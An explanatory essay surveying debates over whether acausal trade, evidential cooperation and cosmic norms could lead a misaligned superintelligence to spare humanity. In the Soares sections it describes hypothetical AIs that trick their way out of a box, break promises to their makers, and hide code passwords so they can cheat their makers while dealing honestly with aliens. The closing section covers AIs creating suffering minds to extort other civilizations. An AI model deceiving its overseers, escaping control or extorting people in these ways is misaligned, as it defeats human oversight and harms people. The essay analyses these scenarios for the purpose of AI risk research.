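Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, with a few paragraphs by Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on functional decision theory. Soares kept hearing people suggest that a paperclip-maximizing AI would leave humanity a few stars because agents who follow logical decision theory (LDT) are good at cooperating. He thinks these people mistake cooperation, which the AI would use only to get more paperclips, for friendliness. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* is a reply to his post.

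He makes the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A character called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, without trying to predict what the player will do. An LDT agent takes both boxes, because leaving the $1,000 behind would gain it nothing. People who build a paperclipper by accident are like Omicron. They release the AI regardless of what it will do afterwards, so it has nothing to gain by rewarding them, and it uses their planet for paperclips.

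### Bargaining with an AI in a box

People would have something to trade if they still had the AI locked in an isolated computer. They could offer to release it in exchange for half the reachable universe. Soares expects the AI would trick its way out, or "hack through you like butter". But he thinks the deal would fail even if nobody could manipulate the people who control its release.

Suppose the humans study the AI's code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise to give them half the universe. That would be worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than what they can expect from the next AI, so they let it out. Much later, the AI works out that they would have released it whether or not it was going to keep its promise, because they couldn't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one. Keeping the promise would halve its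 paperclips and gain it nothing, so it breaks it. The humans' 50% estimate was wrong because a decision based on a guess gives the AI no reason to be honest.

To strike a real bargain, humans would have to release the AI only if it was going to keep its side, so they would have to work out from its code what a far more intelligent version of it will do in the distant future. An AI has a reason to make itself easy to read if it would keep the bargain, but it has a stronger reason to look easy to read and then cheat. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its code that only a superintelligence could understand. It cooperates with partners who can read the password and cheats everyone else, so it can betray its makers and still trade with advanced aliens. Some aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that had done this, but Soares doubts that many would mind, and they would have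 to withhold more than half a universe's worth of trade to change the AI's behaviour.

People would also have to check that the AI had promised the right thing, since "nice things" might mean human-shaped piles of paperclips. Soares concludes that anyone who could verify all this could probably build an aligned AI and skip the bargain. In his example, people would tell a misaligned AI that they will leave it on a disk unless it writes the code for a new AI, one they can verify would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want after careful thought. If the first AI refused, they would try another. They would end up with 99.9% of the universe instead of half, without having to trust a promise.

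Matolcsi accepts this argument against the schemes Soares had in mind. Matolcsi's own plan doesn't require people today to read an AI's code, because the civilization that rewards the AIs has superintelligent help and plenty of time to study them.

### One star system

Soares also imagines a critic who gives up on half the universe and asks for a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach. The critic argues that the AI gained nearly everything by getting out of its box, so leaving its makers one star would be worthwhile if there were more than a 10⁻²⁴ chance that its release had depended on its doing so. To the critic, it seems absurd to rule out so small a chance.

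Soares thinks a superintelligence could. The chance of getting heads on about 80 coin tosses in a row is 10⁻²⁴ (he says "75ish"), so 80 independent pieces of evidence that each halved the odds would be enough. With a star at stake, the AI could justify studying the people who released it very closely, for example by scanning their brains or watching recordings of them inspecting the wrong part of its code. Soares grants that people are probably better than chance at telling safe AIs from dangerous ones. But this AI knows what its own code was, so it only has to find out whether these people, looking at that code, would have kept it locked up if it had been going to cheat. If they got it wrong, they will have left evidence of their mistake.

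The argument is weak because it assumes the evidence is independent. If somebody is feeding the AI false data, the brain scans and the recordings are both worthless, so they can't push the odds below the chance that this is happening. Matolcsi finds it hard to see how a young AI could be confident that no vastly richer civilization controls what it sees, since it can't know what computers exist outside its world. This possibility doesn't help people who merely have an AI in a box, but it matters a great deal if the AI thinks it may be in a simulation.

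Greenblatt objected in the comments that Soares had mostly argued against a claim that few careful people make. He agreed that humans wouldn't get half the universe, but thought misaligned AIs were somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what existing humans want, through trade or otherwise. By Soares's figure for one star's share of the universe's resources, even a trillionth would be a trillion star systems. Greenblatt also noted that Soares leaves payment by outsiders until the end and comes close to admitting that it might work.

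### Why outsiders might buy something else

Soares allows that some friendly aliens might have so much matter, and gain so little from each extra bit, that they would build heaps of paperclips to save a few species. He doubts there is enough of this generosity for every species that would need it. Outsiders could spend their resources on countless other things, such as giant gold obelisks, and few outsiders have any reason to care about humans in particular.

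Even outsiders who care about people in general might not trade with a paperclipper for humanity's survival. They want to do as much good as possible with their resources, and Soares argues that the same resources support more flourishing civilizations where an aligned AI is already in charge. In a universe that a paperclipper controls, they have to give the AI something in exchange for matter, and arranging the deal wastes some of what they offer. Soares thinks a successful humanity might do better to buy the stored minds of dead aliens from AIs it meets at the edge of its own territory.

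Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar argument in the comments on Matolcsi's post. If humans succeed, they could recreate Earth as a reserve in the universe they control, which would probably be much easier than persuading a hostile AI elsewhere to leave the original alone. He described trade as a multiplier on success. Trade lets people who win some universes exchange part of what they won for something in the others, but it doesn't give them more to exchange.

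This reasoning is convincing if the aim is to create as much value as possible, whoever enjoys it. It is much less convincing to someone who wants particular people not to die, because a new Earth elsewhere doesn't save them. Matolcsi found it maddening that Soares and Yudkowsky warn parents that AI will kill their children and then consider about a billionth of humanity's future resources too much to give up. Habryka answered that losing humanity's whole future is vastly worse than the deaths of a few billion people. Soares also stressed that nearly everything an Earth-based civilization could have reached would be lost, whatever aliens might do for the dead. By that measure, humans gain almost nothing even if the deal goes through, though people who care most about those now alive could gain a lot.

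Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to trade with, because the AIs in other branches would want many different things. Perhaps humanity survives in 1% of branches, another 1% contain AIs that want paperclips, another 1% contain AIs that want gold obelisks, and so on through a very long list. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits of information to specify what a misaligned AI wants. That would make about 10³⁰ possible AIs, far too many for any civilization to trade with.

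Matolcsi replied that no civilization has to compensate every misaligned AI. Each civilization can simulate how misaligned AIs arise and let a quantum event pick one to compensate, so that different branches compensate different AIs. If a certain kind of AI makes up one part in 10³⁰ of those that take over, it also receives one part in 10³⁰ of the compensation, and it gains as long as the total compensation is more than the total given up. He worried that he might have made a mistake, because reasoning about acausal trade is hard. The averaging seems sound, provided the surviving civilizations guess accurately enough which AIs arise.

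### How many coin flips from success

When a reader of the 2022 post suggested that branches where humans succeed could use their resources to help the others, Soares replied that there may be hardly any such branches. Someone can see a 20% chance of success without believing that 20% of branches succeed, because they may think that nearly all branches starting from today go the same way but not know which way. Similarly, a physicist might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the speed of light can be broken, and still not expect one photon in every billion to break it.

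To show how fast the survivors' buying power could disappear, Soares supposed that humanity would need 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go its way. The branches where all 75 do have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. A paperclipper that cares about all branches in proportion to their weight would value everything the survivors own at that fraction of a universe, so they would have to give it all up for almost nothing. They would get about 0.3 of a star if the reachable universe holds 10²² stars, or about 26 stars if it holds 10²⁴, as Soares's figure for one star system implies.

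The deal would fail long before that point if sparing Earth delayed the AI by a year, which by Ord's figure would lose it one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Even if the survivors gave everything they had, they could be no more than about 32 coin flips from success. If they gave only the smaller share that Matolcsi thinks people would readily give, their chance of success would have to be at least one in 500, or about nine flips. With that share and a delay of only a month, the limit would be nearly 13 flips.

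Matolcsi thinks the payers could come from branches that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilization similar enough to ours, so it is a mistake to count only branches that split off today. They qualify as long as his writing down the plan here is evidence that somebody there would carry it out. He also suggests that successful civilizations could simulate less competent ones. Then an AI whose makers were obviously hopeless couldn't conclude that nobody like them ever succeeds, because it might be in one of those simulations.

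Soares argued that people in branches that split off recently would want to save us because they are almost the same people as us, but nearly all of them die when we do. He added that branches that split off long ago include more successes, but the people there have an enormous number of doomed populations to look after and less reason to favour ours. Matolcsi answered that these older branches are also very numerous, so the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones is what matters.

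Matolcsi and Greenblatt then used Soares's own career to argue against the 75 flips. Greenblatt guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never existed. Since tiny chance events decide who is born, a single quantum event 35 years ago could have changed humanity's odds by that much, which is vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Even ten years ago, a few such events might have spared him an illness and given him one more week of work. In a 20-year career, that week would change the odds by about one part in ten trillion. Matolcsi said that if Soares thought his work could make so little difference, he should be buying bed nets to prevent malaria.

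Soares replied that it can make sense to work for an outcome that physics has already settled, as long as nobody knows which way. He also explained that 75 was only the number of flips at which the survivors couldn't buy a star, and that he had never meant it as an estimate. He thought that fewer than 75 flips starting 50 years ago would very likely have been enough to save humanity. Starting from 2024, in the worlds where humanity is doomed, his best guess was more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

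The career argument is good evidence against survival odds as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. It doesn't show that the odds are anywhere near one in 500, which the deal needs if sparing Earth means a year's delay, and Greenblatt himself said that a survival rate of one in ten billion would be rough for trade. Nobody in the exchange had a way to calculate what share of civilizations like ours succeed.

### An insurance pool

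Greenblatt also argued that civilizations could all benefit from insuring one another before they know whether they will keep control of their AIs. He imagined three planets of aliens, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The aliens would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. Without insurance, each planet's people have a 50% chance of survival. If any planet that keeps control compensates the AIs on the others for sparing their makers, everyone lives unless all three planets lose control, so the chance of survival rises to 87.5%.

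Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat who asks to join a cancer insurance pool. Others might give him money out of charity, but they wouldn't insure him. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. Even if each planet could work out by thinking harder whether its risk was 99.99999% or 0.0000001%, they would all have preferred to make the deal first. An updateless agent would stick to the deal after learning its risk, just as it would share its winnings after a coin toss.

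Soares agreed that a competent civilization would probably spend resources to save branches where its own history went wrong. He didn't think it would need a prior commitment, because it would prefer a multiverse in which those branches survive. But he thought that humans who need strangers to insure them are offering a bad deal, because a competent civilization could find better uses for the resources it sets aside for insurance. For example, if a small group of rogues in its past might have launched an AI too early, it could work out quite precisely what that AI would have wanted and provide it. Soares also found it suspicious that members must join without considering how competent they are. He compared this to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print, and he expected that most of those who signed would be as doomed as we are.

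Greenblatt said the pool could consist only of civilizations that look to Soares about as capable as ours, so it wouldn't depend on fooling more competent ones. He understood Soares to put the chance of takeover at around 85%. Given that estimate, he thought it would be surprising if more than 99.9% of such civilizations failed, even if alignment turned out to be very hard, and that one success in a thousand would be plenty to rescue the rest.

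In Soares's summary of the proposal, each successful member spends a millionth of its resources on rescues. If one in a thousand succeeds, that leaves about a billionth of a universe for each member that fails. If distance, transaction costs and competition from other buyers reduce this by another factor of a thousand, a trillionth remains. Greenblatt thinks that is roughly enough to keep people as digital copies, but at Ord's rate it would cover less than two days of delay. Without the last factor of a thousand, which Soares included only for illustration, the share would cover five years.

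Soares suggested that an AI offered too little to spare humanity might not refuse outright, but toss quantum coins and spare humanity in only a small fraction of branches. If it receives a trillionth of a universe and must give up a five-billionth to spare Earth, it could break even by sparing Earth in one branch out of 200.

Soares's main concern was that the pool's members would all fail together. He thought much of the danger came from the possibility that alignment is far beyond any civilization like ours. If the three planets in Greenblatt's example always succeeded or failed together, insurance would leave their chance of survival at 50%. Soares also expected other buyers to outbid the pool, and he worried that aliens might not buy what humans need. For example, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive.

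Soares admitted that he had at first misread Matolcsi's plan, missing that the AI could keep all but one planet's worth of resources. Greenblatt conceded that he had applied an argument for saving one's own or similar species too broadly. He ended by agreeing that kindness was more likely to save humans than insurance was. If there wasn't enough kindness to save humans nearly on its own, he guessed that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risk, and 20% on Soares's. Soares expected other influences on humanity's fate, especially sales of stored minds to nearby aliens, to matter far more than insurance, though he never claimed that insurance would have no effect.

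### What Soares took back

Soares had also argued that distant payers couldn't work out which civilizations had really fallen. He compared them to someone who measures a box of gas that all started in one corner long ago, and tries to work out where every particle is. Describing a plausible arrangement is easy, but singling out the few that could have come from that corner is very hard. The payers would therefore waste most of their resources on AIs that never existed, and each bit of uncertainty would halve what reached a real one. He calculated that with 50 bits of uncertainty remaining and one related branch in a billion surviving, the survivors couldn't buy a star, and he thought 1,000 bits could easily remain.

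Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which worlds are real either, so it can't use details like the strength of gravity or the name of its creator to tell whether it is in a simulation. It should instead judge the odds from how many takeovers are real and how many are simulated.

After many rounds of argument, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 and let judges decide. Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms in private. He accepted that the payers could watch real aliens in their own region, wait until those aliens were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that as their sample. He called part of his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect" and withdrew the suggestion that hardly any aliens would pay because of an agreement.

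He still thought the elaborate scheme amounted to selling humans to local aliens. Instead of hiding and then rewarding an AI for sparing its makers, the aliens could just as well introduce themselves and buy the makers, as long as AIs could predict this and kept copies to sell. Some buyers would be kind, but others would have their own purposes, so he expected any future humans got this way to be strange rather than nice. He mainly advised anyone wondering what they would experience after an AI takeover to expect "oblivion".

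Soares said he was often happy to add that aliens might buy people's stored minds. But he didn't think every warning about AI needed this caveat, just as advice to wear a seatbelt doesn't need a note about exotic kinds of immortality. The title of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits it.

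## The case that compromise and shared norms benefit everyone

An AI that spares Earth in return for a few planets still takes nearly everything else. Some researchers hope acausal trade could do more than save the people now alive. They think agents throughout a large universe could spend part of their resources on one another's values, which would improve the whole long-run future, even where humans never lose control of their AIs.

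*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced the idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent that practises ECL adopts a general policy of promoting other agents' values when doing so requires little sacrifice, because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same. It doesn't look for a particular partner or try to predict that partner's offer.

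### Evidence about a billion strangers

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Each C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If everyone defects, each gets $5, and if everyone cooperates, each gets $38. The players know from the letter that they were chosen because they think alike about such problems. Cooperating costs $5, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability that each other player cooperates by at least 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The link between any two players can be quite weak because there are so many of them.

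In a large universe, the players are civilizations and the payoffs are whatever they value. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 to agents in other places who care about such things. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things but also of suffering she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to help the other's cause.

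Most agents will be much less alike than the twenty players. Suppose that 99.99% of them don't correlate with a given agent on this decision, and that its cooperation raises the chance that each of the remaining 0.01% cooperates by only one percentage point. If that remainder numbers a billion, the agent should still expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. Oesterheld distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else. Here the agent can be confident of a good result, provided the others decide mostly independently of one another.

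Oesterheld also considers whether cooperating might make some agents less likely to cooperate. A few agents may do the opposite of whatever their reasoning recommends, but in a large population, most agents can't be doing the opposite of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. He shows that the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero when n is large, while it can be as high as 1/4.

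### Exchanging goods at a 50% gain

To find out how much an agent should help others, Oesterheld supposes that n agents all make the same choice. Each can produce b_u units of value for itself or b_other units for each of k agents picked at random. If everyone helps, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any given helper, so it expects to receive n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other units from the n helpers. Helping is therefore better whenever k × b_other is greater than b_u. If each agent can help only one other, it should help whenever it can produce more value for that agent than for itself, which means giving its own values no priority.

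In the earlier example, one agent wants gold monuments but lives among iron, and the other wants paperclips but lives among gold. Suppose that with all its resources, the first can build 100 monuments or make 150 crates of paperclips, and the second can make 100 crates or build 150 monuments. If they work for each other instead of themselves, each gets 150 units of what it wants rather than 100. For a civilization that controls billions of galaxies, that 50% gain is worth vastly more than a planet.

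If these two were the only agents, the first would give up 100 guaranteed monuments by making paperclips. It would gain only if this raised its probability of receiving the 150 monuments by more than about 67 percentage points. The calculation is different in a universe with many agents.

### Why large numbers may not be enough

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem among a large number of players, each in its own universe. Each player knows its own type, which consists of its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common each type is among the other players. The model assumes that a player's expected value is the sum of what it produces for itself and what everyone else produces for it. This holds for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, but not for someone who cares about the average across all universes.

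When there are very many agents, each one's own production hardly matters to it. If an agent adopts a policy of compromise, it loses mainly because all the other agents with its values compromise too, and make less of what it wants. It gains because agents with other values cooperate and make more of what it wants. Compromise is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the loss, after weighting each by how common the agent believes the agents producing it are. If all agents have the same values, there is no such gain, so they have nothing to trade.

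Suppose an agent that wants monuments believes that half of all agents share its values and the other half want paperclips. Without an exchange, it expects 50 monuments per universe. If each side makes what the other wants, it expects 75. If it believes that only 45% of agents want paperclips, the exchange raises the expected number from 55 to 67.5, a gain of 23%. If it believes that 40% do, it gains nothing. When both sides underestimate how common the other is, a trade that would have benefited both may not happen.

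Treutlein thinks doubts about whether other agents reason similarly enough for ECL can be included in these same beliefs. This exposes a weakness in Oesterheld's appeal to the number of agents. Suppose the two types are equally common, and that an agent's choice to cooperate raises the probability of cooperation by s for each agent that shares its values and by d for each agent that has the other values. The agent loses 100 × s for every agent of its own type and gains 150 × d for every agent of the other. Cooperating benefits the agent only if d is more than two thirds of s, whether there are two thousand agents or a billion, because the number of agents multiplies both the losses and the gains.

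DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that d may well be much smaller than s. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. He thinks this gives humans and early AIs reason to doubt that ECL should change what they do, and that the same reason probably applies to advanced superintelligences.

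Oesterheld had considered a similar objection, that people might correlate only with near-copies of themselves, who would want the same things anyway. He was sceptical because a decision theory is compatible with almost any set of goals. An EDT agent can reason its way to compromise in the same way whether it wants monuments or paperclips. But he acknowledged that decision theory is too unsettled for firm conclusions. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* treats influence through correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of whole agents, so two very different minds could still match on whether to compromise. It also warns that an agent may be able to use only a small fraction of its influence.

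Diminishing returns create gains from trade even when neither side is better at producing what the other wants, but these gains shrink quickly if each side believes the other is rarer. Suppose each type values what it gets in each universe at the square root of the resources spent on it there. If both types believe they are equally common, they should split every universe evenly, and both gain 41%, as in the coin-toss deal. If each believes that only a quarter of agents belong to the other type, the best deal is for each to give away 10% of its resources, and each gains about 5%. If each believes that only a tenth do, each gives away just over 1% and gains about 0.6%.

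As agents become less confident that the others exist, they give less and also put less weight on what they expect to get back. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", a term he takes from Stuart Armstrong. The gains from trade shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. In that case, a small gift is worth a great deal to a value system that would otherwise get almost nothing.

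### What humans might owe to AIs

Finnveden's 2023 essay *Implications of ECL* bases its practical consequences on the principle that people who accept ECL should benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with theirs. If this includes misaligned AIs, humans might owe them something. CLR's *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on ECL, includes two titles that state the main questions: "Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?" and "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?"

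Suppose that humans control as many universes as paperclippers do. Humans value their share of each universe at its square root, and paperclippers value theirs in direct proportion. Under a compromise, humans give 2% of each of their universes to paperclips, and paperclippers give 1% of each of theirs to what humans want. Humans lose about 1% of the value of each universe they control and gain 10% of that value in each one the paperclippers control. The paperclippers gain 2% and lose 1%. Both sides are better off, and people have a future in universes where they would otherwise have none.

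The two sides need correlations of different strengths. By the earlier reasoning, humans benefit if their choice provides at least a tenth as much evidence about paperclippers as about other humans. For the paperclippers, the figure is one half. If humans gave 10% instead of 2%, paperclippers would need only a tenth, but humans would need slightly more than half. A generous offer can therefore make up for an AI's doubts about the correlation only if humans have few doubts themselves.

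Humans living today need not make this choice themselves. Oesterheld thinks one of the most important things they can do is make sure that their descendants, who will understand the problem better, cooperate in this way. An aligned superintelligence deciding how to use its universe may be much more like a paperclipper in the same position than any human is. Both could reason very well and know that they control a universe and that others like them exist.

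Humans also wouldn't have to check that any particular AI had kept its side, which was the main obstacle to bargaining with an AI in a box. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that ordinary acausal trade usually requires such verification, but ECL doesn't. In ECL, an agent's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose, so an AI that cheats has evidence that others like it cheat too.

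Humans might need to do part of their side of an acausal trade before any AI takes power. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that in some universes, agents with other values may be in charge while the early AIs they are building happen to share human values. People who want those AIs treated well have a reason to treat early AIs here well, regardless of how the AIs here behave. The commenter was less sure that ECL gives people a reason to keep promises to early AIs. Breaking such promises would be evidence that other civilizations break theirs, but this would matter only if keeping promises across universes made early AIs more willing to trade.

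### From trades to norms

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch argues that most people picture acausal trade wrongly. In the usual story, civilization A simulates civilization B, which simulates A simulating B, and so on, until the two work out a deal. Critch, who has proved theorems about when such deals are feasible, thinks it would be far more efficient for each to write out an argument about the other. The two FairBots reached agreement this way, using Löb's theorem. Critch recommends a simpler result, Payor's lemma, which takes only six lines of logic.

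Critch also thinks that looking for one partner at a time is inefficient, and that a civilization would do better to work out what distant civilizations generally value and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. Civilizations could also agree on rules against harming bystanders and refuse certain kinds of trade. He calls this arrangement an acausal society and expects its norms to matter more than any single bargain. He thinks human moral philosophy is already a very rough attempt to discover such norms, since it asks what anyone who reflected on how to behave would agree to.

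The norms Critch considers most likely concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people think "get my consent before entering my home" is a more serious rule than "copy this season's fashions", and Critch believes this is because the first concerns a boundary. Under such a norm, aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, and civilizations that can never visit should get it before filling this part of the universe with copies of themselves.

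*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) gives a fuller account of how strangers could settle on the same norms. Two people who must meet in Paris tomorrow, but can't discuss where or when, will probably both choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. If ten strangers are trying to join them, the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess, which makes everyone more willing to go. Similarly, if very different civilizations all had to say whether lying is good or bad, and each tried to give the most common answer, most would probably say it is bad. The post stresses that this is a claim about what they would say, and doesn't by itself show that lying is bad.

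Critch had another reason for writing about norms. Several people had told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He blames the way people usually present the subject, especially their focus on the worst trades imaginable, and adds that this focus is a poor way to arrive at good trades. He doesn't think the subject's ideas are dangerous to someone who reasons about them carefully. His caution against dwelling on the worst cases is sensible for anyone who finds the subject frightening, though it doesn't settle whether advanced agents would make threats.

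He presents shared norms as a reason for people to be somewhat kinder to each other, but doesn't claim that they will protect humanity or solve AI safety. Humans often treat one another badly despite having norms against it, and he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey cosmic norms.

A reviewer of Critch's post agreed that abstract reasoning would matter more than literal simulation, but doubted much of the rest. Searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computation, and Critch had offered little mathematics to support the importance of boundaries. Human ethics may also be a poor guide to what aliens agree on. The reviewer wrote that, for all anyone knows, most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that humans have never thought of.

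### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) makes a more ambitious argument that humanity should fit in with an existing order. By "cosmic host" he means the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, who might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, people running simulations, or gods. He thinks the host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. This world might be a simulation, the universe might be infinite, or there might be many universes.

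The host can use acausal trade to influence places it can't reach, and its members can use it to coordinate with one another. These members may have developed norms, much as people developed club rules and the Geneva Conventions.

Bostrom thinks humans would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. The host may treat humans and their interests better if they do. He illustrates the moral case by comparing humanity to a passenger in a train compartment where everyone else wants the window open. The passenger should leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. Humans might also defer to the host's moral opinions, as they would to its views on physics, because it knows so much more than they do. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence that people build to be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates widely and doesn't insist on having its own way.

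The powerful beings that make up the host may want humans to solve alignment. Bostrom observes that human values are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people, for example, would rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs tend to want as much as possible, and to want different things, the host might prefer a human-aligned AI as a neighbour because it would be easier to accommodate.

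*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that his account depends on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligent AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and expand through space, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. Even if the host exists, its norms would benefit humans only if they gave some weight to what humans want.

### Whose values would count

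In the exchange of monuments and paperclips, both sides had the same resources, so an even swap seemed fair. Suppose instead that a giant civilization has 1,000 units of resources and a small one has 1, and that each can use one unit of resources to make either 1 unit of its own good or 1.5 units of the other's. If they gave both goods equal weight and maximized total production, the giant would spend all its resources on the small civilization and get back 1.5 units of what it wanted. It would never agree to this, because it could make 1,000 units on its own. Oesterheld makes the same point about a compromise that gives equal weight to the preferences of a millionaire and a beggar.

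Both can gain only if the giant gives between two thirds of a unit and 1.5 units in return for one unit from the small civilization. Oesterheld suggests that gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes. In that case, both gain about 0.08%, which is almost nothing for the small civilization. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. He thinks it could serve as a Schelling point because it follows from a few plausible axioms. Under this rule, the small civilization gains about 62%.

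The second result depends on treating the giant as one party. If it were a thousand separate civilizations with the same values and one unit each, each of their gains would count in the product, and the small one's gain would fall to about 0.1%. A compromise can therefore favour a value system because its supporters are powerful or because they are numerous. If most of the agents who practise ECL are misaligned AIs, most of what the compromise produces will benefit them. People who have already lost control of their world have no resources to contribute.

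The compromise could also require humans to promote things they dislike. Treutlein shows that the outcome is efficient only if every participant maximizes the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Oesterheld accepts that opposing values should cancel out when their supporters have equal resources. He quotes Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control agree to give some of their money to a cause they both support. But if the resources are unequal, the stronger side still gets some of what it wants. If distant agents overwhelmingly favoured something that humans find horrible, a human civilization that joined the compromise might have to help produce it.

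Agents who join such a compromise still have some protection that outsiders lack, because they can refuse any deal that leaves them worse off on balance than if everyone pursued their own values. Treutlein found that a group of agents can sometimes do better by abandoning the general compromise and making a smaller one among themselves. If agents' values add up across universes, some compromise is always stable, provided that those who break away expect the most damaging response the others could make while efficiently pursuing their own values. But if the others would just go back to acting for themselves, there may be no stable compromise. The strongest civilizations might then compromise only with one another and leave humans out.

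Oesterheld answers the worry that weak agents have nothing to offer. He imagines six people in a ring, each of whom can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but if all six reason alike, each does better by giving. A powerful civilization may likewise have reason to help a weak one that can never help it, because its own choice is evidence about the choices of civilizations more powerful still. This requires the weak civilization to reason in the same way, so an AI that spares humans on these grounds has to regard them as fellow cooperators, not just as creatures it could be kind to.

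Weak agents would do even better if the strong ones were updateless, as Oesterheld thinks they should be. An updateless AI would reason as if it didn't yet know who would control Earth, so it might give the losers a generous share, like the coin-toss winner who still gives half away. An AI that bargained only from its present position would not have this reason to share.

Norms raise the same problem of who counts as a member. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that civilizations might agree more readily that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch's reviewer feared that advanced agents might not consider humans developed enough to count, or might take humans' treatment of animals as proof that humans don't respect the weak either. A norm of respecting boundaries would then protect only the agents who had agreed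 to it, and a paperclipper could follow it while taking Earth apart.

Bostrom is aware that humans may not like the terms. He says the host might count votes in several ways, such as one per person, one per civilization, one per unit of energy, or with extra votes for the powerful, and that humans shouldn't simply insist on whichever seems fairest to them. He thinks the host might well prefer that humans fail at alignment if almost all alignment failures produced AIs with the same goal and the host consisted mostly of such AIs. As a limiting case, he describes a superintelligence so loyal to the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. People who built such an AI would be trusting the host with their future before knowing anything about what it wants.

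## The case that acausal trade would harm humans

A paperclip-maximizing AI that takes Earth apart kills everyone, but it has no reason to make people suffer, or to create more people in order to hurt them. Acausal trade could give it a reason. A distant agent might offer it something in return for making people suffer, or the AI might use their suffering to extort concessions from civilizations that care about them. Humans could also lose if an AI that shares their goals bargains badly. It might give away most of their future in a foolish deal, or it and its trading partner might both refuse to compromise and end up worse off.

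*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, ranks cases in which agents deliberately cause great suffering among the largest risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. The preface to the group's research agenda states the group's belief that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AIs or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of future suffering, but it offers no estimate. Most of the agenda deals with AIs that can interact directly, and acausal reasoning is one topic in its last part.

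### Human minds as hostages

A threat works only on an agent that cares about the harm. Nobody could sway a paperclipper by threatening to torture people, but a civilization that cares about people might give up a great deal to prevent it. Suppose a paperclipper controls one universe and a humane civilization controls another, which the paperclipper can never reach. The paperclipper adopts the policy of running a trillion miserable human minds unless the civilization turns a hundredth of its galaxies into paperclips. It has no use for the minds except as a threat. If the civilization predicts the policy and complies, the paperclipper gets its paperclips while giving up almost nothing. If the civilization refuses and the paperclipper carries out the threat, a trillion people who would otherwise never have existed live in misery.

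If distant civilizations would give up planets to protect people, they might save humanity from a hostile AI, but they would also give an AI with no interest in humans a reason to create some as hostages. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post pointed out that it is hard to say what counts as a threat, since an AI about to destroy Earth is already implicitly threatening the people on it. If nobody were going to pay, the AI would still use Earth for paperclips, but it would not create minds to make them suffer. Paying it to leave Earth alone is therefore an ordinary purchase, while paying it not to create those minds is giving in to extortion. Distant civilizations would have to tell these cases apart by prediction alone, and if they mistook extortion for a purchase, they would reward hostage-taking.

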